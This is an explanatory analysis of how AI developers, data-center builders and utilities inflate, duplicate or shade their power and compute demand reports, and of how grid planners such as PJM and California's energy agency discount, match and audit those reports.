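A company can shade a report without making a false statement by choosing which quantity to report. Suppose an AI developer has land for a 2,000 MW campus, will start with 500 MW, and expects it to draw 350 MW on average. The developer can tell investors about the 2,000 MW, ask the utility for 500 MW, and mention 350 MW at a town meeting. A neutral body can prevent this by asking every company for the same quantity at the same date.

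Whether a company shades a report up or down can depend on what its readers fear. OpenAI gave investors a lower spending target in February 2026, when many of them thought its plans were reckless.

There is more evidence that companies hide their plans than that they understate them. Utility Dive reports that data-center developers buy land through vaguely named companies and use non-disclosure agreements to avoid alerting competitors or local opponents. This secrecy leaves forecasters with missing data more often than with low figures.

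Utilities that pass on the companies' figures also have incentives to raise them. In most of the United States, utilities earn guaranteed profits on what they spend on power plants and the grid, according to St. John's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* points out that some utilities that no longer own power plants want states to let them do so again, and that their main argument has been PJM's recent capacity auctions. A high load forecast strengthens that argument. If a data-center developer overstates the demand it expects by 20% and the utility adds 10% to that figure, the forecast is 32% above what the developer expects (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32).

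Large customers sometimes argue for lower forecasts. St. John reports that Microsoft challenged Georgia Power's forecast as potentially too high, partly because it included projects with no settled location. Microsoft has clean-energy goals, and it objected that the utility might buy too much carbon-intensive power.

### Ordering more than you need

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, explained why buyers exaggerate their orders in a shortage. Suppose two AI developers each need 60 units of compute, but the chip maker can supply only 100 and shares them in proportion to orders.

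| A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 | 135 | 40 | 60 |
| 300 | 300 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each need 60 units, and the 100 units available are divided in proportion to their orders. If both order honestly, each gets 50. A can get all 60 by ordering 90, but B then gets only 40 and has a reason to order 135. Each developer must order one and a half times as much as the other to receive 60, so the orders keep growing until something stops them, such as a limit on order size.

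In the last row, both developers order five times what they need and receive what they would have received by ordering honestly. Neither can return to honest ordering on its own, because A would receive only 17 units if it ordered 60 while B still ordered 300. The chip maker sees orders for 600 units when real demand is 120. If it doubles its output to 200, each developer takes 60 and cancels the rest, and 80 units go unsold.

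In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere (1999) showed that many rules for dividing supply encourage buyers to inflate their orders, but some don't. For example, the chip maker could offer each developer up to 50 units and pass on any that one of them doesn't want. Ordering 300 would then bring A no more than ordering 60. However, the equal split ignores how much each developer would earn from the chips. Cachon and Lariviere proved that no rule can both make buyers order honestly and maximize their combined profits.

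How much developers exaggerate their AI chip orders depends on how chip makers divide supply and whether buyers can cancel. A developer that has to pay for everything it orders takes a real risk by ordering 90, since it might receive all 90 if B drops out. If supply rises to 120 or more, neither developer needs to exaggerate. Orders that buyers can cancel are therefore least reliable during a shortage, which is also when sales figures understate demand the most.

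### What a planner can believe

A planner who knows that companies exaggerate might try to subtract the exaggeration. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies reports that nobody can check and that carry no direct penalty for being false.

Suppose a region's new data centers will need between 0 and 10 GW, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the figure. The planner wants to build exactly that much. The company wants the planner to build 1 GW more, perhaps because other customers will pay for the spare capacity. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones.

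If the planner believes exact figures, a company that expects to need 4 GW will report 5 GW. If the planner learns to subtract 1 GW, the company will report 6 GW, and if the planner subtracts 2 GW, it will report 7 GW. The planner can't believe any exact figure, because the company can inflate its report to offset each correction.

A vaguer report can be. If the company may say only "below 3" or "above 3", a planner who believes it builds for the middle of the range, which is 1.5 GW or 6.5 GW. The company then compares two possible misses:

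| Real demand | What the company wants | Miss if it says "below 3" | Miss if it says "above 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 3 GW | 1.5 GW | 3.5 GW |
| 3 GW | 4 GW | 2.5 GW | 2.5 GW |
| 4 GW | 5 GW | 3.5 GW | 1.5 GW |

A company that needs 2 GW tells the truth because exaggerating would bring it 6.5 GW, far more than it wants. The dividing line has to be at 3 GW. With a line at c, the planner builds c/2 or (c + 10)/2, and a company whose demand is exactly c must find both equally bad. The amount it wants, c + 1, therefore lies halfway between them:

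c + 1 = (c/2 + (c + 10)/2) ÷ 2

c = 3

Asking companies to report only whether they need more or less than 5 GW would not keep reports honest. The planner would build 2.5 GW for a report of "below 5" and 7.5 GW for "above 5". A company that needed 4.5 GW but wanted 5.5 GW would falsely say "above 5", because 7.5 is closer than 2.5 to what it wants.

Without any report, the planner would build 5 GW and miss by 2.5 GW on average. The vague report cuts the average miss to 1.45 GW. The planner still builds 5 GW on average (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 6.5), which equals average demand. So if the planner understands the company's motive, shading removes most of the detail from the report but doesn't cause overbuilding on average. A planner who took exact figures at face value would build 1 GW too much nearly every time.

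The more the company's preferred capacity differs from the planner's, the less its report can convey. If the company wanted 0.5 GW more than the planner did, it could credibly choose among three ranges to report. If the gap were 2.5 GW or more, the planner couldn't believe anything the company said. A deposit or minimum payment can make reports more informative because it reduces how much spare capacity the company wants.

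Real utilities treat precise requests with suspicion. In September 2024, EPRI surveyed 25 large utilities, and at ten of them data-center requests totaled at least half of current peak load. None of those ten expected data centers to account for more than 35% of peak load five years later, according to Utility Dive. A company that expects its request to be cut has another reason to ask for more.

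### Forecasts for chip-making machines

Suppliers of chipmaking machines also have to act on forecasts that customers can withdraw. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2004) studied one buyer of custom-built equipment and a group of its suppliers. Terwiesch and colleagues measured "forecast inflation" as the share of forecast orders that the buyer never placed. If the buyer forecast ten machines and bought eight, inflation was 20%. They also measured how often and by how much the buyer revised its forecasts, and compared both measures with how well suppliers met its requested delivery dates.

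Suppliers gave worse service when the buyer's forecasts had been unreliable, and the buyer gave more inflated forecasts to suppliers that had delivered late in the past. Each side's behavior gave the other a reason to continue. But the measure of inflation also includes orders the buyer sincerely planned and later dropped, so it is closer to an upper limit on shading than an estimate of it.

A supplier that starts work before the customer signs may have to store the machine or lose the order, and one that waits may deliver late. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues took the times at which one supplier started work and calculated which costs would make those choices sensible. The supplier acted as if a cancellation cost about twice as much as a delay, and storage about three times as much as a delay.

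Take only the cancellation and delay costs, and let p be the chance that the customer buys. Starting early is worthwhile when the expected cost of delay exceeds the expected cost of cancellation:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

p > 67%

Adding storage costs would make the supplier even more cautious. A customer that is 90% sure of its order wants the supplier to start now. But if the supplier can't tell this order from others that are only 50% likely, it waits, and the honest customer also gets its machine late.

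*Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) found that long relationships between companies can support truthful forecasts because each side can punish the other for lying. This works best when the industry is stable, the companies value the relationship and excessive forecasts are fairly easy to detect. AI developers and chip makers deal with each other repeatedly, but their industry is unstable. Exaggeration is also hard to detect in a shortage, since a developer that ordered 90 units and received 60 can accept them all without revealing whether it needed 90. A data-center developer may deal with a given utility only once, which would leave the utility no later chance to punish a lie.

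### People lie less than the theory predicts

Managers may exaggerate less than they profitably could. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) tested this in laboratory experiments in which one participant played a manufacturer and another a supplier. The manufacturer had private information about demand and sent the supplier a forecast, which cost nothing to send, wasn't binding and couldn't be checked. The supplier then decided how much capacity to build.

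The manufacturer in this game benefits from plentiful supply, and the supplier pays for any unused capacity. The manufacturer therefore wants extra capacity so much that, in standard theory, its forecast should be unrelated to what it knows, and the supplier should ignore the forecast.

The forecasts did convey information, and suppliers used them, even when participants had no reputation to protect and no complex contract. Zheng later wrote that people's decisions fall between complete trust and absolute mistrust. Suppose a supplier would plan for 5 GW without a report and receives a forecast of 8 GW. It builds 8 GW if it trusts the forecast completely, 5 GW if it doesn't trust it at all, and 6.5 GW if it gives the two figures equal weight.

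These results are a good reason not to discard companies' reports just because the companies have a motive to shade them. They are much weaker evidence of how much an AI developer would shade its reports, because participants in a laboratory risk small sums, while a developer competing for chips may have billions of dollars at stake.

### One data center, several requests

Developers can file duplicate requests without exaggerating any of them. The developer in the earlier example, which applied for 200 MW at five utilities, gave each the project's correct size. But hiding the other applications is a form of shading, because it leads each utility to overestimate the chance that the project will come to it.

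Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who runs the grid-software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that there are "conservatively" five to ten times as many requests as data centers being built. She said even Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times more projects than they are likely to need, because they can't be sure of getting power and permits at any one site. Jonathan Koomey told St. John that a company may approach five or more utilities about one data center. If every company approached five for each data center, requests would outnumber projects five to one even if no company exaggerated or abandoned its plans. Neither figure comes from matching applications to projects and counting them. Atkinson's ratio also compares all requests with current construction, although some requests are for sites that companies will start building later.

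Utilities often can't tell which requests are duplicates. Developers proposed at least 11 data-center campuses around Minneapolis and St. Paul after 2020, and by early 2025 only Meta had begun construction. Zachary Ruzycki, who plans power supplies for Great River Energy, a local cooperative, told Utility Dive that some of the requests could be duplicates but there was no good way to tell which.

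American Electric Power (AEP) reported a similar gap in October 2025. Its raw queue held requests for 190 GW, but customers had committed to only 24 GW by 2030, including 18 GW from data centers (S&P Global, 2025). Requests without commitments are often early-stage projects rather than fictitious ones. A year later, AEP had contracts for 84 GW, though some run past 2030, and much of the increase probably came from projects already in the queue.

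Each year, utilities ask PJM, their regional grid operator, to add large new customers to its demand forecast. PJM's 2025 forecast included about 19 GW of these additions for 2028. For the 2026 forecast, utilities requested 32 GW, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents households that could pay for a forecast that is too high. PJM (2025) found that requests without a firm commitment far exceeded what national limits on data-center growth would allow, and reduced them. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026) reports that in January 2026 PJM lowered its forecast of total peak demand in summer 2028 by 4,414 MW from the year before. The reasons included stricter checks on large customers and weaker assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy.

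### 90 gigawatts or 65

The best-known national comparison is *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), from the consultancy Grid Strategies. Utilities' forecasts for 2030 included roughly 90 GW of data-center growth, while market analysts' figures pointed to no more than about 65 GW. The consultancy concluded that the utilities' forecasts were probably about 25 GW too high, or almost 40% above the analysts' figures.

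Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’* attributes the gap to technology companies that reserve several sites but plan to build on only one. This is probably part of the reason, but Wilson and colleagues leave open whether the utilities have the amount of demand wrong or only the timing. A delay alone could explain the gap. If the 90 GW arrived evenly over five years, utilities would add 18 GW a year, and a delay of about 17 months would remove 25 GW from the 2030 total. All of those data centers could still open by the middle of 2032.

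The 65 GW may also be too low. The investment bank TD Cowen projected it in mid-2024 from expected chip shipments, and chip sales have grown very quickly since then. The tracking firm Cleanview separately counted about 60 GW of data centers due to open before the end of the decade, but its count may miss some projects. If the right figure is 80 GW, the utilities' figure would be only 10 GW too high.

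Wilson and colleagues found another error, unrelated to shading by AI developers. The forecasts imply that new load of all kinds will draw 96% of its peak on average, while Dominion's large data centers in Virginia averaged 82%. For 10 GW of new peak load, that is the difference between 84 and 72 TWh a year. Some utilities seem to assume that data centers run at full power almost all the time, though growth in off-peak uses such as electric heating also raises the 96%. This error makes the energy forecast too high, but it can't explain the gap between 90 and 65 GW in peak load.

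Deliberate exaggeration could therefore account for anywhere from almost none to most of the 25 GW. To narrow this range, a forecaster would need to match applications across utilities and record why each missing project failed to open.

### Half the capacity on time

Goldman Sachs's estimate that 50–60% of the US data-center capacity scheduled for the next year or two will open on time is easy to misread as a claim that the rest is imaginary. Suppose companies schedule 20 GW every year for five years and open 55% of it on time. What happens to the other 45% makes a large difference:

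| What happens to the late 45% | Open after one year | Open after five years |
|---|---|---|
| It opens one year late | 11 GW | 91 GW |
| Companies cancel it | 11 GW | 55 GW |

The two cases look identical after one year, but after five years the forecast of 100 GW is about 10% too high in the first case and 82% too high in the second.

Delay probably explains most of the shortfall in Goldman Sachs's estimate. By the time a site is a year from opening, the company has usually bought land and started construction, so it would lose a lot by abandoning the project. It may still announce an opening date it privately considers optimistic, to please investors or attract a tenant. A forecaster can detect this shading only by comparing the announced date with the company's own construction schedule.

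A low on-time rate also doesn't necessarily make short-term load forecasts too high, because forecasters can allow for delays. PJM (2026) compared its 2025 forecast for large customers, most of them data centers, with their actual demand at the July peak. The forecast was about 7,735 MW, and actual demand was about 8,170 MW, or 6% more. The actual figure omits some areas with no published data, so the real excess was probably a little larger. But the forecast was made only a few months ahead, when most of the sites were already running, so its result is no reason to trust forecasts for 2030.

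### When a high forecast starts to cost money

In 2026, PJM changed what its utilities could gain from a high forecast. Its July auction left it 6,831 MW short of the capacity it wanted for 2028/29, so it proposed a special purchase from new power plants, with contracts of up to 15 years. FERC accepted most of the plan in September but suspended it for five months, partly because PJM hadn't justified how it would divide the cost, according to the National Law Review.

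PJM (2026) explains that under the revised plan, each area pays according to how much its large customers' load is expected to grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29. Utilities supply those growth figures. If a utility adds 1,000 MW to its forecast and PJM buys another 1,000 MW as a result, the purchase would cost about $200 million a year, or $3 billion over 15 years. This assumes the highest average price PJM will accept, $555 per megawatt per day.

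Utilities have since lowered their forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). PJM had secured 149,182 MW and wanted 156,013 MW, a gap of 6,831 MW. Lowering the amount it wanted by just 4% is enough to shrink that gap by 91%, to about 630 MW, so the drop doesn't mean that 91% of the demand was false.

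The lower forecasts could mean that utilities exaggerated before, when a high figure cost them little, or that they are now shading downward. Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM's Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* had predicted that forecasts might become more conservative once they carried real costs. Developments Today's *PJM's Latest Proposal Shows How Quickly Large-Load Growth Is Rewriting Power Planning* reports that Jefferies also expected caution, because households could end up paying if PJM bought too much. The forecasts may also have fallen because some data centers were delayed past 2028/29, moved to another region or dropped out.

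PJM will also buy less if large customers sign their own contracts with power plants, even with no change in demand. The 630 MW could still change, because utilities will report new figures before bidding opens on March 1, 2027.

A forecaster could tell these explanations apart by tracking the projects that utilities removed. If the data centers are running in summer 2028, the new forecasts were too low. If they open in 2030, the original forecasts had the wrong date. If they open in Texas, PJM's forecast was wrong, but a national one might not have been. Only the projects that never open anywhere could have been exaggerations from the start, and even some of those will have been real plans that failed.

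## Can incomplete and shaded reports be corrected?

A forecaster can correct a total without knowing which projects in it are exaggerated. If half of similar past projects never opened, the forecaster can count half of today's requests, regardless of why individual projects fail. This works only if the forecaster has a record of past requests and companies keep reporting in the same way. Grid planners have started to build such a record for data centers, but nobody has one for AI developers' compute plans.

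### From a list of projects to a forecast

The usual method is to multiply three numbers for each project and place the result in the year the project should open:

Expected demand = requested capacity × probability of completion × utilization

In this formula, grid planners use "utilization" to mean a site's highest demand as a share of the capacity it requested, not its average use. Here are three imaginary projects:

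| Project | Requested | Chance of completion | Utilization | Expected demand | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under construction | 200 MW | 90% | 70% | 126 MW | 2028 |
| B, has applied for power | 400 MW | 50% | 70% | 140 MW | 2029 |
| C, has made an inquiry | 1,000 MW | 10% | 70% | 70 MW | 2031 |

The forecast is 126 MW in 2028, 266 MW from 2029 and 336 MW from 2031. The last figure is about a fifth of the 1,600 MW requested. No single project will use the amount listed for it. Project C will draw either 700 MW or nothing, so an engineer designing its substation can't use the 70 MW figure. The formula is meant for long lists, where projects that open make up for those that don't.

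The timing also depends on how quickly a site fills up. If A's load grows in equal steps over seven years, it adds 18 MW a year and reaches 54 MW in the third year. If the site fills up in three years, its load is 126 MW by then.

### The factors in California, PJM and Texas

California publishes the most detailed set of factors. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) explains how the state's energy agency turned 23,278 MW of requests, reported by seven utilities in December 2025, into a forecast for 2040. The agency assumes that 70% of the capacity with a signed agreement will be completed, 33% of the capacity with an active application, and none of the capacity for which a company has only made an inquiry. It makes an exception for Silicon Valley Power, a city utility with many data centers, and counts all of that utility's requests because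 new projects usually replace the ones that withdraw. The calculation is:

- Signed agreements: 4,442 MW × 70% = 3,109 MW
- Applications: 9,391 MW × 33% = 3,099 MW
- Silicon Valley Power: 1,038 MW × 100% = 1,038 MW
- Total after utilization: 7,246 MW × 67% = 4,855 MW

When planning local power lines, where a shortage is harder to fix, the agency raises the three completion rates to 100%, 50% and 10%. This increases the total from the same requests by 52%, to 7,381 MW.

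The evidence behind these percentages is thin. The 67% comes from Silicon Valley Power, where it was the upper end of what existing data centers used. Bessasparis and colleagues cite a similar figure from the utility PG&E, but there it was the average. If new sites peaked at 55% of their requested capacity instead of 67%, the forecast would fall by 18%. The agency used its judgment to set the completion rates after talking to utilities about past completions, withdrawals and duplicates. It acknowledges that California has little history with large data centers, especially those built for AI. Agency staff reviewed the forecast's inputs at a workshop in August, so the next update may use other values (California Energy Commission, 2026).

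The agency also corrects implausible dates. Some companies without a signed agreement had reported that they would start using power in 2025, and the agency moved their start dates to 2028. According to slides for the California Energy Commission's *2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026), its main scenario also replaces the reported schedule with the seven-year ramp for any project above 40 MW that, under that schedule, would use more than half its capacity, or more than 100 MW, in its first year.

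PJM used simpler factors for its 2026 forecast. It assumed a utilization of 70%, unless evidence supported another figure, and at least 36 months to reach full demand (Mooney, 2026, *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*). Power Magazine reports that PJM also counted less load from projects without firm commitments, depending on how likely they were to be completed. The analysis firm Modo Energy puts utilities' requests for 2030 at roughly 60 GW, of which PJM accepted 34 GW.

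PJM's guidelines for the 2027 forecast set no fixed percentages (PJM, 2026). Instead, PJM works out utilization and ramp rates each year with utilities and industry sources, and can allow for regional differences. This makes the method more flexible than California's but harder for outsiders to reproduce. A project counts as firm only if it is backed by both a commitment, such as a service contract, and money already put up.

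The table shows how much 1,000 MW of signed load adds to each forecast once the site is full. It includes ERCOT's factors for Texas, which are based on its experience with earlier projects.

| Forecast | Completion | Utilization | Timing | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, main scenario | 70% | 67% | Seven-year ramp | 469 MW |
| California, local planning | 100% | 67% | Utility's schedule where available | 670 MW |
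| PJM, 2026 | No standard discount if firm | 70% | Ramp of at least three years | 700 MW |
| Texas | Half of the request in all | Included in the half | 180 days late | 500 MW |

The highest figure is almost 50% above the lowest for the same kind of contract. Real differences between regions could explain some of this gap, but nobody has enough completed projects to show it.

All these figures are for peak demand. To forecast energy, a planner also needs the average load. In California's meter data, this was 85% to 90% of a site's own peak, so a site that requests 1,000 MW would peak at 670 MW and average 570 to 603 MW. Bessasparis and colleagues found lower averages in one large utility's territory, where fewer than half of the data centers averaged more than 80% of their peak.

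None of the factors applies to compute. A neutral body would have to measure separately how likely an AI developer's order for a million chips is to be delivered and installed.

### Matching duplicate requests

A forecaster looks for duplicates by comparing the owner, size, location and opening date of each request. Exact matches are rare, because developers use different company names and may change the design for each site, so the forecaster often has to estimate the probability that two requests are for the same project. If two 200 MW requests have a 70% chance of being the same project, the expected total is 260 MW (0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 400).

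It is easier to ask customers about duplicate requests. For the 2027 forecast, PJM makes utilities ask customers without firm commitments whether they have applied elsewhere, including outside PJM's region. If a developer has applied for the same 200 MW project at five sites, two of them in PJM, PJM would normally count two-fifths of it, or 80 MW. PJM can give more weight to a site that has passed important milestones, such as getting permits, according to its *Manual 19* (2026) slides. It drops a request if the utility reports that it may be a duplicate but doesn't supply the number of sites, the locations and the megawatts.

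PJM can't easily check answers about requests outside its region. In a PJM *LAS Stakeholder Feedback Poll* (2026), one respondent still asked how PJM avoids counting a project twice across its own zones.

Forecasters also have to avoid correcting for duplicates twice. If a project is 80% likely to be built and has requests in at five equally likely sites, each request has a 16% chance of completion. A completion rate based on past requests will already be about that low, so a planner who divides it by five to remove duplicates gets 3.2%. This could easily happen in California, where the agency allowed for duplicates when it chose its completion rates.

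Sometimes the forecaster itself counts a project twice. California's agency keeps a separate list of "known loads", projects that utilities expect on their local grids. In December 2025, it removed about 1,500 MW of double-counted data centers from PG&E's part of that list.

### When a company doesn't answer

Matching removes duplicate entries for the same project, but a company may also be missing from the data entirely. For example, a neutral body might ask five AI developers, A to E, how much compute they plan to have in two years, in millions of H100-equivalents, and get no reply from E.

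| Developer | Has now | Plans to have |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| E | 1.0 (outside estimate) | No answer |

When a company doesn't answer, statisticians usually estimate its figure from similar companies, which is called imputation. The four companies that answered plan to grow from 5 million to 12 million, or 2.4 times. If E grows at the same rate, it will go from 1 million to 2.4 million, and the total will be 14.4 million. Using the slowest and fastest growth rates among the four gives a total of 14 to 15 million.

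That range is too narrow because it assumes that E is like the others. E may have stayed silent because it is planning something unusual, such as a very large cluster or a sharp cutback. The neutral body can instead work out the lowest and highest totals consistent with the evidence. If E has contracts for 1 million that it can't cancel, and the supply of chips limits it to 6 million at most, the total lies between 13 and 18 million. A careful body would publish 14.4 million as its estimate and 13 to 18 million as the bounds, and explain that the estimate assumes E resembles the other four.

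Bounds are informative when one company in five is missing. Most eligible data centers hadn't reported to the European register, so bounds for it would be extremely wide unless outside records could narrow the range of what the missing centers might use.

PJM takes a third approach and counts missing data against the request. If a customer doesn't answer the question about duplicates, PJM counts that toward classifying the request as a duplicate, and it can reject or discount an incomplete submission. The rule gives companies a reason to reply, but it lowers the forecast if they stay silent anyway. Leaving E out entirely would give a total of 12 million, which is below the lower bound.

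Forecasts based on requests also omit projects that companies haven't yet proposed. After an earlier round, the California Energy Commission (2025) noted complaints that its forecast was too low because it ignored new applications, and PG&E had reported substantially more requested capacity in December than in September. The agency's current forecast flattens after the mid-2030s because it contains only projects that companies have already proposed, and discounting those requests can't account for later ones.

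The consultancy Charles River Associates, which PJM hired to make an independent forecast, adds "generic projects" for demand that isn't on any list yet, according to its *LAS Meeting* (2026) slides. It bases the number of these projects on its national forecast, so any error in that forecast carries over to the PJM forecast.

### Errors that more reports can't remove

Collecting more reports reduces the effect of unrelated errors but doesn't remove a bias that all the reports share. Suppose real demand is 100 units and a neutral body averages several estimates of it. A shared bias adds 20 units to each estimate, and a separate random error typically moves it 30 units up or down.

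| Number of estimates | Random error of the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 36 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 9 | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| 100 | 3 | 20 | 20 |

The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates, so nine estimates reduce it from 30 to 10 (30 ÷ √9). The total error is the square root of the sum of the two parts' squares, which for nine estimates is √(10² + 20²), or about 22. Adding more estimates can't reduce the total below 20, because the other part doesn't shrink.

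A large sample can also make the result look more reliable than it is. The 100 estimates would average about 120, and a standard calculation from their spread would give a 95% range of 114 to 126, well above the real figure of 100.

The same is true when a neutral body adds up companies' plans. If five AI developers each report 20% more than they expect to need, the total is 20% too high, and adding fifty more developers who do the same doesn't change that. The body can only find the bias by comparing the reports with something that doesn't share it.

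### Adding an estimate from chip sales

One such comparison uses chip sales. Suppose AI developers' plans add up to 30 million H100-equivalents, while an estimate from chip sales and factory capacity gives 20 million. The neutral body believes the outside estimate is typically off by 4 million, and the reported total by 2 million once the body has removed the bias in the reports.

The standard method weights each figure by one divided by the square of its typical error. That is 1/4 for the reports and 1/16 for the outside estimate, so the reports get 80% of the weight. The answer then depends on how much the body thinks the developers exaggerated:

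| Assumed exaggeration | Reports after correction | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | 28 million |
| 20% | 25 million | 24 million |
| 50% | 20 million | 20 million |

The answer varies by 8 million across the rows, even though the data are the same in each. If the body isn't sure about the 20%, it should trust the corrected reports less. Raising their typical error from 2 to 4 million gives the two figures equal weight, and the combined estimate becomes 22.5 million.

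If neither of the two sources were biased, they would differ by 10 million only about one time in forty. At least one is therefore probably biased, but we can't tell which from the gap alone. For example, London Economics International's estimate of chip supply turned out to be far too low, so scaling utilities' forecasts down to match it would have added an error.

The gap could also be real unmet demand, which chip sales don't include. The two figures are not fully independent, because chip makers base their production partly on developers' orders.

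Charles River Associates combines the two kinds of evidence differently, using its national forecast to set the total for PJM and the list of projects to determine where and when the load appears. It bases the national forecast on expected AI use, modeled on how quickly Americans took up the internet, and then caps it according to the supply of chips, power and materials. This method avoids relying on developers' requests for the total, but it depends on other questionable assumptions. One is that power demand for AI training will fall by 2% a year after 2032, because developers will have run out of public data and will build smaller models.

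The cap can also make the forecast for later years too low. If demand of 100 GW grows 20% a year but suppliers can support only 110 GW in the first year, the model starts the second year from 110 GW and reaches 132 GW, rather than the 144 GW it would have reached without the cap. It never adds the missing demand back, even if supply catches up. That is reasonable if the customers gave up, but it underestimates demand if they were only waiting.

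### What happens when companies know the discount

Critics object that companies can use a published discount to work out how much to exaggerate. California counts an application at about 22% of the requested capacity (33% × 67%), so a company that wanted 100 MW in the forecast could apply for 450 MW.

Most data-center developers have little reason to do this. They want power for their own site, and a higher statewide forecast does little to help them get it. Fees, deposits and minimum payments also tend to rise with the size of the request. California's discount, moreover, depends mostly on how far a project has advanced. A 100 MW project counts for 22 MW as an application and 47 MW once the developer signs an agreement. The forecaster wants to encourage signing, as long as it commits the developer to something. If utilities offered agreements that were cheap to abandon, more doubtful projects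 would sign, and the 70% would soon be too high.

Lists of requests can change quickly. Baustin (2026) reports in *California boosts estimate of data centers' power demand* that PG&E's requests grew from about 12,000 to 15,000 MW between September and December 2025. A completion rate based on older projects therefore has to be applied to many new ones, though the growth isn't evidence of exaggeration.

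The objection is stronger when the reader of the report hands out something scarce, as a chip maker does, or when the company reporting benefits from the total. Even then, a forecaster can correct for exaggeration that stays constant. Suppose AI developers together need 500 units each year:

| Year | Reported | Discount, based on earlier years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | Count 67% | 500 |
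| 2 | 1,000 | Count 67% | 667 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Count 50% | 500 |

The forecast is wrong in the second year, when developers exaggerate more than before, and is accurate again once the forecaster has seen the outcome. The correction takes a year in this example, but the discount could be wrong for much longer for data centers that take several years to build and fill. An industry-wide discount also gives honest developers a good reason to start exaggerating. A developer that needs 100 units and reports 100 in the third year is counted as needing only 50.

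PJM's 2027 rules offer some protection, because the discount isn't known in advance. PJM compares each utility's adjusted total with the consultant's forecast and its range of uncertainty. Take a consultant's forecast of 4,000 MW with a range of 3,000 to 5,500 MW, and assume that the state regulator has no comments (if it has, PJM averages in a figure that reflects them):

| Utility's total | PJM's result |
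|---|---|
| 2,500 MW | 4,000 MW, or 2,500 MW if the utility prefers |
| 3,500 MW | 3,750 MW, or 3,500 MW if the utility prefers |
| 5,000 MW | 4,500 MW |
| 5,500 MW | 4,750 MW |
| 6,000 MW | 4,000 MW |

If the utility's total is within the range, PJM averages it with the consultant's figure, so an extra 100 MW from the utility raises the result by only 50 MW. If the total is above the range, PJM ignores it. A utility that wanted to exaggerate would therefore do best to report exactly 5,500 MW, the top of the range, but utilities had to submit their figures in September, before the consultant presented its forecast in October. They meet the consultant privately while it is finishing its work, so they may be able to influence the range.

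The rule doesn't protect against low figures, since a utility can always keep a total below PJM's result. This matters more now that a high forecast can leave a utility's customers paying for new power plants.

### Comparing adjusted forecasts with outcomes

PJM has begun to publish comparisons of large customers' forecast and actual demand, which could settle how well these corrections work. Its 2025 forecast was off by 6% overall, but the errors were larger in some zones. According to PJM, large customers in Dominion's zone used 5,563 MW at the July peak, 12% more than forecast, while those in the zone of New Jersey's PSE&G used 255 MW, 12% less than forecast. PJM withheld the figure for Baltimore because it came from a single customer.

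Sussler (2026), in *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*, asked on behalf of Maryland's consumer advocate whether PJM can link metered load to the individual requests behind the forecast. Without that link, nobody can tell whether the forecast misjudged the share of requested capacity that would be completed or the share of completed capacity that would be used. Suppose a forecaster expects 60% of 1,000 MW to be completed and 67% of that to be used, for a forecast of 402 MW. If companies completed only 40% but used all of it, demand would be 400 MW. The forecast would look almost perfect even though both percentages were badly wrong, and the errors might not cancel out next time.

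A useful comparison would list the original requests, each adjustment and the later outcome for every forecast. Respondents to PJM's poll asked for much of this, including separate results for each zone and each year's forecast, and errors split into delays, downsizing, cancellations and low use. Over several years, the adjusted forecasts should come closer to the outcomes than both the raw requests and a simple extension of past growth. If completion rates within each category fall after a forecaster publishes its discounts, companies may be exaggerating their requests to offset the discounts, though a slump in AI investment would also lower completion rates.

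California published its factors in April 2026 and doesn't expect projects that had only applied for power by then to open before 2028. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) gives January 2027 as the publication date for the first forecast under PJM's new rules. Neither method can therefore be properly tested for at least a year or two, and forecasts for 2030 can't be checked until that year.

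## Can rewards and audits make honest reporting pay?

Discounting a company's report corrects for shading after the fact, and fails when the amount of shading changes. A neutral body could instead pay companies more when they report what they believe, or fine those it catches misreporting. Such a scheme is incentive-compatible if each company does best by telling the truth. These schemes are fairly easy to design on paper. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used one in several reviews of what network companies may charge, but decided in 2019 to drop it.

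### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment from its forecast and the later outcome. As Khalfan and Roger define it, the rule is "proper" if forecasters expect the highest payment when they report their true belief. Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who proposed a rule in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A version of it for quantities is:

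Payment = fixed fee − k × (report − outcome)²

The body chooses k, which sets the size of the penalty for a given error. Suppose an AI developer thinks it is equally likely to need 80,000 or 120,000 chips. In thousands of chips, a report of 100 will miss by 20 either way, so the squared miss is 400. A report of 110 will miss by 30 or 10, so the average squared miss is 500, and for a report of 120 it is 800. Inflating the report by s adds s² to the average squared miss, so the developer does best by reporting 100.

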